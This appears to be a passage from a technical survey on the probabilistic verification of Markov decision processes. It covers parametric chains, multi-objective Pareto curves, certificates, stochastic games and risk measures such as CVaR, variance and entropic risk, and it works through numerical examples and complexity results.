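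### Parametric chains

Suppose the vehicle drives fast with probability $p$ on each move, where $p$ is a design parameter, and slow moves crash with unknown probability $c$. Each move from Start leads to Goal with probability $0.5 + 0.3p$ and to Crash with probability $0.05p + c(1-p)$. The probability of ever reaching Goal is

$$f(p,c) = \frac{0.5 + 0.3p}{0.5 + 0.35p + c(1-p)}.$$

This formula answers many questions at once. It meets the requirement of 0.95 when

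$$c \le \frac{0.025 - 0.0325p}{0.95(1-p)}.$$

A vehicle that never drives fast passes if $c$ is at most 0.026, and one that decides by coin toss passes only if $c$ is at most 0.018. For $c = 0.01$, the designer may raise $p$ to 0.67, the limit found at the beginning.

For any finite parametric chain whose graph stays the same for all parameter values, the reachability probability is a ratio of two polynomials. It solves a system of linear equations, and Cramer's rule expresses the solution as a ratio of determinants, which are polynomials in the parameters. But with 20 states, ten parameters and transition probabilities that are linear in the parameters, each polynomial may have up to 30 million terms. If the number of parameters is fixed, the size of the polynomials is polynomial in the number of states, and an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some parameter values make the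 reachability probability meet the threshold.

This problem is ETR-complete when there is no limit on the number of parameters. It belongs to ETR for the same reason as the search for randomised controllers, with the parameters as additional unknowns.

It is ETR-hard because chains can evaluate polynomials. A path with two steps of probability $x$ and $y$ contributes $xy$, and a random first step adds up several such terms with positive weights. Negative terms seem impossible, since probabilities can't be negative, but the identity

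$$-xy = (1-x) + x(1-y) - 1$$

replaces $-xy$ with two products that a chain can produce and a constant that one can move into the threshold. Asking whether a polynomial exceeds a given number somewhere on the unit cube is therefore the same as asking whether some parameter values make a small chain reach Goal often enough.

Finding parameter values is also equivalent to finding a randomised memoryless policy for a POMDP. The policy's unknown action probabilities are the parameters, and states with the same observation share them. In the earlier example of the robot at one of two locked doors, the parameter is the probability of picking the first key. Conversely, each parameter of a chain can become an observation at which the agent chooses between two actions. States that use the same parameter get the same observation, so the agent must choose with the same probabilities in all of them.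 A finite-state controller with a given number of nodes works in the same way, with one set of parameters for each pair of node and observation.

The meaning of the answer depends on whether the designer chooses the values or the environment fixes them. If the designer chooses them, one safe choice is enough. If they are unknown properties of the environment, the inspector must check that *all* possible values are safe, and a single unsafe one refutes the certificate. When a system has both kinds, as in the formula for $f(p,c)$, the question again has the existential–universal form, because the inspector must check whether the designer can choose values that are safe for every possible value of the unknown ones.

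### Several possible environments

Sometimes there are only a few possible models. A warehouse robot may have to work in one of three buildings, or a vehicle may have one of two types of brakes. A multiple-environment MDP is a finite list of MDPs, and the agent isn't told which one is the true model. It is the fully observed version of the hidden-model POMDPs for which Hudák and colleagues extracted controllers. A policy's value is again its probability of success in the environment where it does worst.

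Memory helps even though the agent sees the state, because past outcomes reveal information about the environment. Randomising can help too. If a robot has one attempt to open a lock and doesn't know which of two keys fits, choosing a key at random guarantees a 1/2 probability of success, whereas always using the same key guarantees nothing.

One can also treat the environment as a hidden part of the state and assign it starting probabilities, which gives a POMDP. By the minimax theorem, the worst-case value equals the best achievable average under the least favourable starting probabilities. For the robot with one attempt, these are 1/2 for each key. These POMDPs are posterior-deterministic, like the one with the uncertain brakes, so the algorithm of Fijalkow and colleagues approximates their reachability values. A small change in the starting probabilities changes the best average only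 slightly, so a program can approximate the worst-case value by running the algorithm on a fine grid of starting probabilities and taking the lowest result.

In 2025, Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues gave a direct algorithm for parity objectives that needs doubly exponential space. They also proved that deciding whether the value is 1 is PSPACE-complete, and that it takes polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed. For POMDPs in general, no algorithm can solve either problem.

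### The price of rectangularity

Now suppose the robot can try as many keys as it likes. Only key 1 fits the lock in one environment, and only key 2 fits in the other. The robot can try both, so it gets through with probability 1 in either case. A rectangular model treats whether key 1 fits as independent of whether key 2 fits. It therefore allows a case where neither key fits, which is true in neither environment, and the robust value is 0.

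The same thing happens less visibly with numerical risks. Suppose a drone flies ten legs heading east and ten heading west in a steady wind of unknown direction. The probability of a crash is $w$ on each eastward leg and $0.02 - w$ on each westward leg, for some $w$ between 0 and 0.02. The probability of a crash over the whole flight is then at most 0.183 for any $w$. A rectangular model allows a risk of 0.02 on all 20 legs, as if the wind blew from both directions, and gives a worst-case crash probability of 0.332. If the requirement is a crash probability of at most 0.2, the drone meets it but fails certification under the rectangular model.

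Assuming rectangularity can only add combinations of transition probabilities, so a system that passes is safe for every combination in the original set. A failure may reflect a real danger or a combination that can't occur, and the robust value alone doesn't show which. An inspector can check the worst-case distributions behind the failure, and if they can occur together, the danger is real.

If they are not, splitting the range of the shared parameter can help, a technique known in model checking as parameter lifting. Suppose the inspector divides the range of $w$ into ten equal pieces and runs a rectangular check on each. Within a piece, nature can still choose a different $w$ for every leg, but these values now differ by at most 0.002. The highest crash probability over all ten pieces is 0.199, so the drone passes. With $k$ shared parameters, dividing each range into ten takes $10^k$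 checks, or a million for six parameters.

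## Can several requirements be verified at once?

If the agent sees the full state and every run ends at the first target it reaches, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a single policy can meet several probability requirements at once, though that policy may have to randomise. The problem becomes harder if the policy must be deterministic, if a run can visit several targets, or if there is an opponent.

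Suppose the vehicle has to reach Goal with probability at least 0.96 and take at most 1.6 moves on average. "Always fast" fails the first requirement because it reaches Goal with probability 0.941, though it needs only 1.18 moves. "Always slow" reaches Goal with probability 0.980 but fails the second requirement because it needs 1.96 moves. The vehicle could instead toss a coin before setting off, then drive slowly for the whole run with probability $q$ and fast otherwise. It then reaches Goal with probability $0.941 + 0.039q$ and needs $1.176 + 0.784q$ moves on average. The first requirement holds if $q$ is at least 0.48 and the second if $q$ is at most 0.54. A fair coin therefore meets both, with a probability of 0.961 and an average of 1.57 moves.

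### Pareto curves, randomisation and memory

As $q$ goes from 0 to 1, these pairs of values trace a line segment. No policy can improve on a point of the segment in one value without doing worse in the other. The set of all such points is called the Pareto curve. The achievable pairs always form a convex set, because an agent can choose randomly between any two policies.

Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, prove that in most settings an agent with several objectives needs to randomize only once, at the start. If every policy has finite expected values, an agent with $d$ objectives can obtain any achievable combination of values by choosing at random among at most $d+1$ deterministic policies and following the chosen one throughout. In their example, a commuter during a train strike wants to be on time with probability above 0.9 and to travel for less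 than 27 minutes on average. No deterministic policy meets both requirements, but the commuter can meet them by choosing at random between always waiting for the train and switching to the bicycle after two attempts.

Memory can sometimes replace randomness. A vehicle that drives slowly once and then fast reaches Goal with probability 0.961 in 1.576 moves on average, so it also passes. But if the limit drops to 1.57 moves, no deterministic policy passes, however much memory it has, because starting slowly takes at least 1.576 moves on average and starting fast reaches Goal with probability at most $0.8 + 0.15 \times 0.980 \approx 0.947$. The policy that flips a fair coin at the outset still passes, with an average of 1.569 moves.

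Some combinations of requirements can be met only by a policy that uses both memory and randomness. Suppose a robot is guarding room 1 and can move to room 2 at any time but never return. It must have a positive probability of guarding room 1 forever and a positive probability of guarding room 2 forever. A deterministic robot either stays or leaves, so one of these probabilities is 0. A robot without memory that leaves with positive probability at each step eventually leaves with probability 1. A robot that tosses a coin once and remembers the result can guard each room forever with probability 1/2. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, use an example of this kind to show why their algorithms must consider policies that use both memory and randomness.

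### A linear program over visit counts

The linear program for a single reachability value has one unknown per state. For several requirements, Etessami and colleagues use one unknown $y_{v,a}$ for each state and action, the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $v$. If $\alpha(v)$ is the probability of starting in $v$, every state outside the targets must satisfy

$$\sum_a y_{v,a} = \alpha(v) + \sum_{v',a'} P(v \mid v',a')\, y_{v',a'},$$

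because the agent leaves a state as often as it enters it. The probability of reaching a set $F_i$ of targets is also linear in these unknowns, so each requirement adds one inequality:

$$\sum_{v,a} P(F_i \mid v,a)\, y_{v,a} \ge r_i.$$

For the vehicle, let $y_f$ and $y_s$ be the expected numbers of fast and slow moves. The program is

$$y_f + y_s = 1 + 0.15y_f + 0.49y_s, \qquad 0.8y_f + 0.5y_s \ge 0.96, \qquad y_f + y_s \le 1.6.$$

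One solution is $y_f \approx 0.588$ and $y_s \approx 0.980$. Slow moves make up 62.5 per cent of the total, so the vehicle can also meet both requirements without memory by driving slowly with probability 0.625 on each move.

When the targets are absorbing, meaning that the agent stays in a target once it arrives, memoryless policies can achieve every combination of probabilities that policies with memory can. To prove this, suppose a policy with memory achieved a combination that no memoryless policy could match. The combinations that memoryless policies achieve form a convex set, so some weighted sum of the probabilities would be higher for the policy with memory than for any memoryless one. But a weighted sum is an ordinary reward, and some memoryless policy maximises it among all policies. Some policies might also circle forever and make the visit counts infinite. To handle these, Etessami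 and colleagues first remove states with no path to a target and then show that every remaining state can keep a positive chance of reaching one.

The linear program's size is polynomial in the size of the MDP and the number of requirements, so it can be solved in polynomial time. It can also maximise one quantity subject to limits on others, which is called a constrained MDP. For example, if the average number of moves is limited to 1.6, the highest probability of reaching Goal is 0.962, at $q = 0.54$. With $k$ such limits, some optimal memoryless policy randomises in at most $k$ states, because a corner of the feasible region has at most $k$ more positive unknowns than there are equations. For discounted rewards, weighting each visit by the discount factor keeps all the counts finite.

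These queries also help verify a system in parts. An engineer may want to show that if a component's inputs meet one requirement with probability at least $r_1$, its outputs meet another with probability at least $r_2$. This means checking that no policy for the inputs satisfies the first condition and violates the second.

### Approximating the whole curve

Checking one combination takes a single linear program, but describing the whole Pareto curve can take much longer. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with $n$ states and only two targets whose curves have at least $n^{c\log n}$ corners for some constant $c > 0$, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. They start from road maps where every road uses two resources, such as time and fuel, and very many routes are best for some weighting of the two. In the MDP, each road may divert the agent to one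 of two targets, and the probability of each diversion falls as the road uses more of the corresponding resource, so good routes on the map become good policies.

An approximation needs far fewer points. Suppose an engineer accepts values within a factor of 1.01 of the best and ignores probabilities below 0.01. About 460 levels, each 1 per cent above the last, cover the range of the first probability. For each level, a linear program finds the highest second probability achievable while the first is at least that level. In general, the time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and in $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted relative error. But each further requirement multiplies the number of combinations of levels, so five requirements would give 460⁴, or about 45 billion.

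An inspector who wants *every* policy to meet a list of upper limits doesn't need the curve, because each limit can be checked separately. A joint limit is more complicated. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe, 2026) describes a system with two actions and two kinds of failure, which occur with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. Both probabilities are 0.005 under one action, and they are 0.009 and 0.001 under the other. Two independent runs under the same choice end in the same kind of failure with probability $p_1^2 + p_2^2$. Suppose this must not exceed 0.00009. Three ordinary computations show that $p_1 + p_2$ is at most 0.01, $p_1$ at most 0.009 and $p_2$ at most 0.005. Together these bounds imply that $p_1^2 + p_2^2$ is at most 0.000082, so every policy passes.

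With more kinds of failure, the inspector must choose which weighted sums to bound. Bao and colleagues pick the direction in which the current bounds extend furthest beyond the safe region, and compare several ways of measuring that distance. They note that methods that approximate the whole curve are limited to two or three dimensions.

### Deterministic policies

Engineers may have good reasons to avoid randomness. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) mentions reproducible debugging, medical treatment and products that should all have the same design. But it also proves that finding a suitable deterministic memoryless policy is NP-complete, even for two requirements.

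The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to a given total. Suppose a dispatcher receives one of four kinds of parcel, with probabilities 4/30, 7/30, 9/30 and 10/30, and sends it to depot 1 or depot 2. Each depot must receive the parcel with probability at least 1/2. A deterministic dispatcher would have to split the numbers 4, 7, 9 and 10 into two groups that each add up to 15, which is impossible, but a dispatcher who chooses the depot by tossing a fair coin meets both requirements. For longer lists, no known method finds an equal split in polynomial time.

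Delgrange and colleagues encoded the search as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. They approximated Pareto curves for 13 benchmarks, including models with tens of thousands of states. Many models had more than $10^{10,000}$ deterministic memoryless policies, so trying each one was infeasible.

### Several targets and LTL formulas

If a run can continue after reaching a target, the agent may have to remember which targets it has visited, as the robot that had to visit $n$ rooms did. Delgrange and colleagues note that the problem is then PSPACE-hard, even for policies that may randomise, and that known algorithms take exponential time. These algorithms take polynomial time for any fixed number of targets.

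LTL requirements can be reduced to absorbing targets. The algorithm builds the product of the MDP with an automaton for each formula. For each end component, it finds which groups of formulas the agent can satisfy together by staying there. For example, a robot might be able to visit a room infinitely often or eventually stop visiting it, but it can't do both. For each such group, the algorithm adds an action that commits the agent to satisfying those formulas and leads to an absorbing state. Solving the linear program then determines how often the agent should make each commitment. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the size of the formulas, the same worst-case bound as for one formula.

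### Certificates for several requirements

A solution of the linear program is a certificate, because a checker only has to substitute the visit counts into the inequalities. A negative answer can have a certificate too. Suppose the vehicle had to reach Goal with probability at least 0.97 in at most 1.6 moves on average. Consider the probability of reaching Goal minus 0.05 times the expected number of moves. The requirements would make this at least $0.97 - 0.08 = 0.89$. But 15/17, or about 0.882, is an upper bound for every policy, since neither action can improve on it:

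$$0.8 - 0.05 + 0.15 \times \tfrac{15}{17} = \tfrac{15}{17}, \qquad 0.5 - 0.05 + 0.49 \times \tfrac{15}{17} = \tfrac{15}{17}.$$

The weight 0.05 and the bound 15/17 are the whole proof.

*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends such certificates to the properties that automata on infinite runs can express, which include all LTL formulas. These certificates must also prove that the end components are correct. They use two numbers for each state of a component to show how to reach a chosen central state and how to get back from it, and further numbers to show that no component could be larger.

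A certificate's size grows linearly with the size of the product MDP but exponentially with the number of requirements. Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether some end component satisfies all of several Rabin conditions is NP-complete. Therefore, if there were always a short proof when no such component exists, NP would equal coNP.

In tests on 167 models, also producing a certificate for the end components added less than 25 per cent to the running time for about 88 per cent of the models. The worst cases, which had more than 15 million states or very many end components, took nearly twice as long or exceeded the ten-minute limit. On 165 complete queries, certification often no more than doubled the running time, but a few queries took far longer.

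### Opponents and hidden states

With one reachability requirement, either the agent or its opponent has a strategy that guarantees its aim, but with several requirements, neither may have one. Suppose an opponent goes left or right, possibly at random, and the agent then raises a red or a green flag. To win, the agent must be certain to raise green if both directions had positive probability, and certain to raise red if only one did. The agent has a winning reply to each opponent strategy, but no single strategy wins against all of them, because the agent sees only the direction taken, not whether the other was possible. In such a game, no single opponent strategy can prove that the agent has no winning strategy.

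*Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) considers an agent playing against an opponent. If the agent must meet every reachability and safety requirement on a list, each with probability 1 or with positive probability, one of the two players always has a winning strategy, and deciding which one is PSPACE-complete. If both kinds of requirement can be combined freely with "and" and "or", the problem is NEXP-hard, and it is unknown whether any algorithm can solve it in general.

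Less is known about numerical thresholds. *Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games* (2016) gives algorithms for games in which one player always has a winning strategy, and for two-objective games that are certain to end. *Approximating Values of Generalized-Reachability Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2019) shows how to approximate the Pareto curve for several reachability requirements to any accuracy. Graf and colleagues note that for combinations of expected total rewards, the exact problem is undecidable if strategies must be deterministic, and that its decidability is otherwise open.

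In a POMDP, the problem is undecidable even with one threshold. Requirements that must hold with probability 1 are easier to combine, because several events each have probability 1 exactly when their conjunction does. Reaching several targets almost surely is therefore a single almost-sure objective, which an algorithm can check using belief supports. For a given finite-state controller, a program can check each requirement separately.

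### Comparing runs and policies

Some requirements compare probabilities with each other instead of with a fixed number. For example, a service robot might have to give two customers the same chance of success. In *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026) study requirements that compare probabilities across different events, starting states or policies. To find a policy that reaches A and B with equal probability, their algorithm computes one policy that maximises the difference between the two probabilities and another that minimises it. If the maximum is positive and the minimum is negative, some mixture of the two policies makes the difference zero.

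One of their examples is John von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin: toss twice, return the first result if the two differ, and otherwise try again. Suppose the probability of heads may change between 0.59 and 0.61 from toss to toss. Exact fairness then fails, but the algorithm confirms that the two outcomes differ in probability by at most 0.1. (The true maximum is about 0.042.)

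A second example is a ring of processes that pass tokens until only one is left. In a faulty version, one process keeps every token it receives. The standard requirement that a single token eventually remains holds with probability 1 in both versions. Requiring all processes to hold a token infinitely often with equal probability exposes the fault.

Checking reachability properties takes time exponential only in the number of different target sets, and polynomial time if the targets are absorbing. Several kinds of equality again become NP-hard to check if policies must be deterministic and memoryless, as in the example of the dispatcher's two depots. More general logics can compare pairs of runs step by step, such as by requiring that two runs always visit a certain state at the same moments. Gerlach and colleagues note that model checking these logics on MDPs is undecidable. The properties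 they study avoid this problem because, once the policies are fixed, each probability can be computed separately on the original MDP.

### On average or in every run

Requirements on expected values and probabilities describe the average over all runs, so policies with almost the same averages can behave differently:

| Policy | Reaches Goal | Expected moves | Runs with more than three moves |
|---|---|---|---|
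| Fair coin at the outset, then always slow or always fast | 0.961 | 1.57 | 6.1% |
| Slow with probability 0.625 on each move | 0.961 | 1.57 | 4.8% |
| Slow once, then fast | 0.961 | 1.58 | 1.1% |

A limit on the last column would be a percentile constraint. Another weakness of the first policy is that its guarantee holds only before the coin toss. Once the toss has selected "fast", the vehicle reaches Goal with probability 0.941, below the required 0.96. Under the second policy, the vehicle's prospects are the same every time it is at Start.

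A requirement on every run is much stricter. No policy can ensure that every run ends within three moves, because each move may return the vehicle to Start. For such a requirement, a verifier ignores the probabilities and assumes the worst possible outcome of each move. A run that returns to Start forever has probability 0 but still counts, so "always slow" would fail a requirement that every run reach Goal, even if slow moves carried no risk of a crash.

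Combining both kinds of requirement can leave the agent without a best policy. *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* (Yamauchi and Tei, 2026) gives an example in which each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 and every run must contain only finitely many attempts. An agent that gives up after $N$ failures succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-N}$. Increasing $N$ brings this probability arbitrarily close to 1, but no allowed policy reaches 1, because the agent must eventually stop, even if every attempt fails.

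Yamauchi and Tei study deterministic finite-state controllers that face an opponent and must satisfy lists of conditions on infinite runs. They show that deciding whether some controller meets a given threshold is coNP-complete. Deciding whether some controller attains the unknown optimum is complete for $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an NP oracle. Unless NP = coNP, the second problem lies outside coNP, so the problem is easier for an engineer who can specify a sufficient threshold.

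## How hard is it to verify rare losses and other risk measures?

A polynomial-time algorithm can find the lowest expected total cost that any policy achieves. The probability that the total stays within a budget is much harder to compute, even for a fixed policy, when costs are large numbers written in binary. Most other risk measures are also harder to optimise than the mean, and entropic risk is the main exception.

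### How an average can hide a rare loss

Policy A costs 1 in 99 per cent of runs and 50 in the other 1 per cent. Policy B always costs 2.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.49 | 2 |
| Value-at-risk, 5% | 1 | 2 |
| Conditional value-at-risk, 5% | 10.8 | 2 |
| Variance | 23.8 | 0 |
| Entropic risk, $\theta = 0.1$ | 9.5 | 2 |

The value-at-risk at level $p$ is a quantile of the cost distribution: the smallest number that the cost $X$ exceeds with probability at most $p$. For A it is 1, because only 1 per cent of runs cost more. It would still be 1 if those runs cost 50 million.

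The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst fraction $p$ of runs. A's worst 5 per cent consist of all the runs that cost 50 and enough of the others to make up the number, so their mean is $(0.01 \times 50 + 0.04 \times 1)/0.05 = 10.8$. The variance is the expected squared distance from the mean. Entropic risk is

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta X}\big],$$

where a larger $\theta > 0$ gives more weight to high costs. It is close to the mean for small $\theta$ and approaches the highest possible cost as $\theta$ grows. By this measure, A is better if $\theta$ is below about 0.027 and B is better above that.

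The next table gives the complexity for total costs that are never negative.

| Measure | Evaluating a fixed policy | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Probability of staying within a budget | PP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME |
| CVaR | at most exponential time | at most exponential time |
| Variance, with a limit on the mean | polynomial time | NP-hard, even with a short deadline |
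| Entropic risk, approximately | polynomial time if costs are small numbers | polynomial time if costs are small numbers |

### Staying within a budget under a fixed policy

Suppose a project has 30 stages. Each independently goes wrong with probability 1/2, and each that goes wrong adds its own repair cost. The probability of staying within the budget is the number of combinations of repairs that fit the budget, divided by $2^{30}$. There are more than a billion combinations, and if the repair costs have many digits, nearly all the combinations may have different totals.

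Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, prove that deciding whether the probability of keeping a total cost within a budget reaches a threshold is PP-complete for Markov chains without cycles. The problem is in PP because a randomised program can simulate the chain once and check the total. PP-hardness is stronger evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness because, by Toda's theorem, a polynomial-time algorithm for one PP-complete problem would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, which contains NP.

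For chains with cycles, Haase and Kiefer show that the problem is in PSPACE and at least as hard as PosSLP, the task of deciding whether a short arithmetic circuit outputs a positive number. As with solutions of ETR problems, repeated squaring can make this number too long to write down. They prove hardness by building a chain whose probability of ending with a particular total is proportional to the circuit's output. Meiburg's upper bound for square-root sums, randomised polynomial time with a PP oracle, also holds for PosSLP, so PosSLP-hardness now adds little to PP-hardness. In 2017 Haase, Kiefer and Markus Lohrey placed a version of the budget problem in the counting hierarchy.

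These results concern exact thresholds. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,500 simulated runs are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, however many digits the costs have.

### Choosing actions on a budget

When the agent has choices, its best action can depend on how much it has already spent. In an example from Haase and Kiefer, the agent has a budget of 5. The first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a safe action that costs 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability.

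| Spent so far | Safe action stays within budget | Gamble stays within budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 |

An agent that plays safe after incurring a cost of 1 and gambles after incurring a cost of 3 succeeds with probability 3/4. Always playing safe minimises the expected cost but succeeds with probability only 1/2.

An algorithm can find such policies by adding the accumulated cost to the state. It makes one copy of each state for every total from 0 to the budget $B$, plus one for all totals above $B$, and then solves an ordinary reachability problem. This takes pseudo-polynomial time, which is polynomial in the value of $B$ but not in its number of digits. If the original model has 1,000 states, the expanded model has about a million states for a budget of 1,000 and about a billion for a budget of 1,000,000. Rounding every cost up to a coarser unit shrinks the model.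 A policy that meets the requirement with the rounded costs also meets it with the true ones, but rounding may make an achievable requirement look unachievable.

For MDPs without cycles, the threshold problem is PSPACE-complete. Haase and Kiefer prove hardness using a game in which the agent's choices alternate with random choices, each deciding whether to add the next number on a list to a running total. It is PSPACE-complete to decide whether the agent can make the total hit a target exactly, whatever the random choices are. A budget sets only an upper limit, so the proof also gives the agent a reason to increase the total. Each number added brings a small probability of immediate success, proportional to its size, and an agent that reaches the end without succeeding this way fails. The agent therefore tries to bring the total as close to the budget as possible without exceeding it.

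With cycles, the problem is EXPTIME-complete if the requirement may combine several bounds, as in "at least 900 and at most 1,000". Even deciding whether an agent can be certain of gaining at least a given utility within a given cost is EXPTIME-complete. Haase and Kiefer left open whether a single budget is as hard. The result by Balaji and colleagues on binary deadlines is closely related, since a deadline is a budget for steps that cost 1 each, but it concerns which first action is best, not whether a probability reaches a threshold.

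The inspector's version of the question, whether *every* policy stays within budget with sufficient probability, has the same complexity.

### Quantiles and percentile queries

A quantile query reverses the budget question and asks for the smallest budget that suffices with probability $\tau$. A program can answer it by binary search, because there is a computable budget that is always large enough. With $n$ states, smallest transition probability $p_{\min}$ and largest single cost $k$, it is about

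$$k\,n\left(\frac{-\ln(1-\tau)}{p_{\min}^{\,n}} + 1\right).$$

For ten states, $p_{\min} = 0.1$, $k = 1$ and $\tau = 0.95$, this is roughly $3 \times 10^{11}$, so 39 budget questions are enough. Quantiles are therefore about as hard to compute as budget probabilities.

Engineers may want to set several percentile targets at once, such as delivery within 30 minutes in half of all runs and within 60 minutes in 95 per cent of them. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives an algorithm for non-negative total costs that takes time polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the size of the query. If there are several kinds of cost and some can be negative, the problem is undecidable.

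For discounted costs, nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide these queries exactly. Such an algorithm would have to determine, for example, whether some infinite sequence of 0s and 1s has a discounted sum exactly equal to a given number, which is a long-standing open problem. Randour and colleagues avoid this difficulty by allowing a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If the requirement fails but would hold with cost limits relaxed by $\varepsilon$, their algorithm may give either answer. Even this version is NP-hard for a single requirement.

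### The mean of the worst runs

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that one can compute CVaR as a minimum:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_p(X) = \min_v \Big( v + \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-v,\,0)\big] \Big).$$

For policy A, the minimum is at $v = 1$, where the formula gives $1 + 0.49/0.05 = 10.8$. For a fixed $v$, the expectation is an ordinary expected cost that counts only the amount by which a run's total cost exceeds $v$. An algorithm can therefore minimise CVaR over all policies by trying the possible values of $v$ and solving an MDP for each.

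This is fast when the cost depends only on the state in which the run ends, because $v$ then has at most one candidate value per end state. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) proves that linear programs solve both this case and the case of long-run average rewards in polynomial time. The result also holds when the agent must meet limits on the mean, the quantile and CVaR together.

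CVaR limits on several quantities make the problem NP-hard, because mixing two acceptable policies can produce an unacceptable one. Suppose one action always earns 5, and another earns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. For each action, the worst 20 per cent of runs earn 5 on average. An agent that chooses between them with a fair coin earns 0 in 5 per cent of runs, 5 in 50 per cent and 10 in the rest, so its worst 20 per cent average only 3.75. Requiring this average to be at least 5 forces the agent to commit to one action, and a series of such commitments can encode the true and false values of the variables in a 3-SAT formula.

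If costs accumulate along the run, $v$ can be exponentially large in the number of states. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) gives exponential-time algorithms for this case and shows that the best policy may need exponential memory. The policy has to track the accumulated cost until it reaches $v$, and then only minimises the expected remaining cost. For a fixed policy, the formula is easy to apply once $v$ is known. The worst 5 per cent of runs take 2.53 moves on average under "always fast" and 6.11 under "always slow", compared with 1.18 and 1.96 over all runs, so the gap between the two policies is much wider in the tail.

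Negative costs, such as refunds, make the problem harder still. Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) recount in *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* that deciding whether CVaR can meet a threshold is then at least as hard as the Positivity problem, which asks whether every term of a linear recurrence is positive. The Skolem problem reduces to the Positivity problem, and *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) still describes the Skolem problem as open.

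### Variance

For a fixed policy with a short deadline, an algorithm can compute the expected total and the expected squared total by working backwards from the end. If a step earns $r$ and the later steps earn $W$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r+W)^2\big] = r^2 + 2r\,\mathbb{E}[W] + \mathbb{E}\big[W^2\big],$$

and the variance is the expected square minus the square of the mean.

*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that finding a policy with a high mean and a low variance is NP-hard, by reduction from the subset-sum problem. In the construction, the run ends immediately with reward 0 half the time. Otherwise, the agent goes through a list of numbers and chooses whether to add or subtract each one. The variance is 0 only if the total is always 0, so achieving zero variance requires splitting the list into two groups with equal sums. The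 dispatcher's parcel numbers, 4, 7, 9 and 10, cannot be split this way. The closest total to 0 is 2 or −2, so the lowest variance is 1.

The agent also can't plan each step from the current state alone. Suppose the first step earns 0 or 1 at random and the agent may then choose to earn 0 or 1. If it remembers the first reward, it can make the total exactly 1 by choosing 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1. A limit on variance can lead an agent to give up reward after a lucky step, which few designers would want.

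Here too, adding the accumulated reward to the state gives a pseudo-polynomial algorithm. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the fact that the variance is the minimum of $\mathbb{E}[(W-y)^2]$ over all numbers $y$. For a fixed $y$, the problem is an ordinary MDP, which leaves only a search over $y$, like the search over $v$ for CVaR. If the policy may depend only on the time and the current state, Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that the problem stays NP-hard even when all the numbers in the input are small, so a pseudo-polynomial algorithm is unlikely. Without a deadline, maximising the mean minus a penalty for variance is EXPTIME-hard.

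### Entropic risk

Entropic risk doesn't require the agent to remember what it has spent. Because

$$e^{\theta(\text{past}+\text{future})} = e^{\theta\,\text{past}} \cdot e^{\theta\,\text{future}},$$

past costs multiply the value of every option by the same factor and can't change which is best. Baier and colleagues' 2023 paper proves that the best policy for total rewards takes one fixed action per state, even against an opponent.

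Suppose each move of the vehicle costs 1, and let $y$ be the expected value of $e^{\theta X}$ under "always fast". Then $y = e^\theta(0.85 + 0.15y)$. For $\theta = 0.5$, this gives an entropic risk of 1.24 moves, and the same calculation for "always slow" gives 2.95. The mean for "always slow" is only 1.96 moves, but its entropic risk is infinite for $\theta$ above 0.713, because $e^{\theta X}$ then grows faster with each further move than the probability of needing that move shrinks.

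Entropic risk also gives a cheap bound on the budget probability. By Markov's inequality,

$$\Pr[X \ge c] \le e^{-\theta c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta X}\big].$$

With $\theta = 0.6$, the probability that "always slow" takes 11 or more moves is at most 0.012. The true probability is 0.0008, so the bound is loose, but computing it doesn't require extra states to track the accumulated cost. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) uses entropic risk for such threshold probabilities.

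Checking an exact threshold is harder than approximating because of the numbers involved. When the base is $e$, the 2023 decidability proof relied on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials. *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (2025) removed this assumption. When the base and all other inputs are rational, the problem reduces to the existential theory of the reals (ETR), so the October 2026 results place it in the counting hierarchy.

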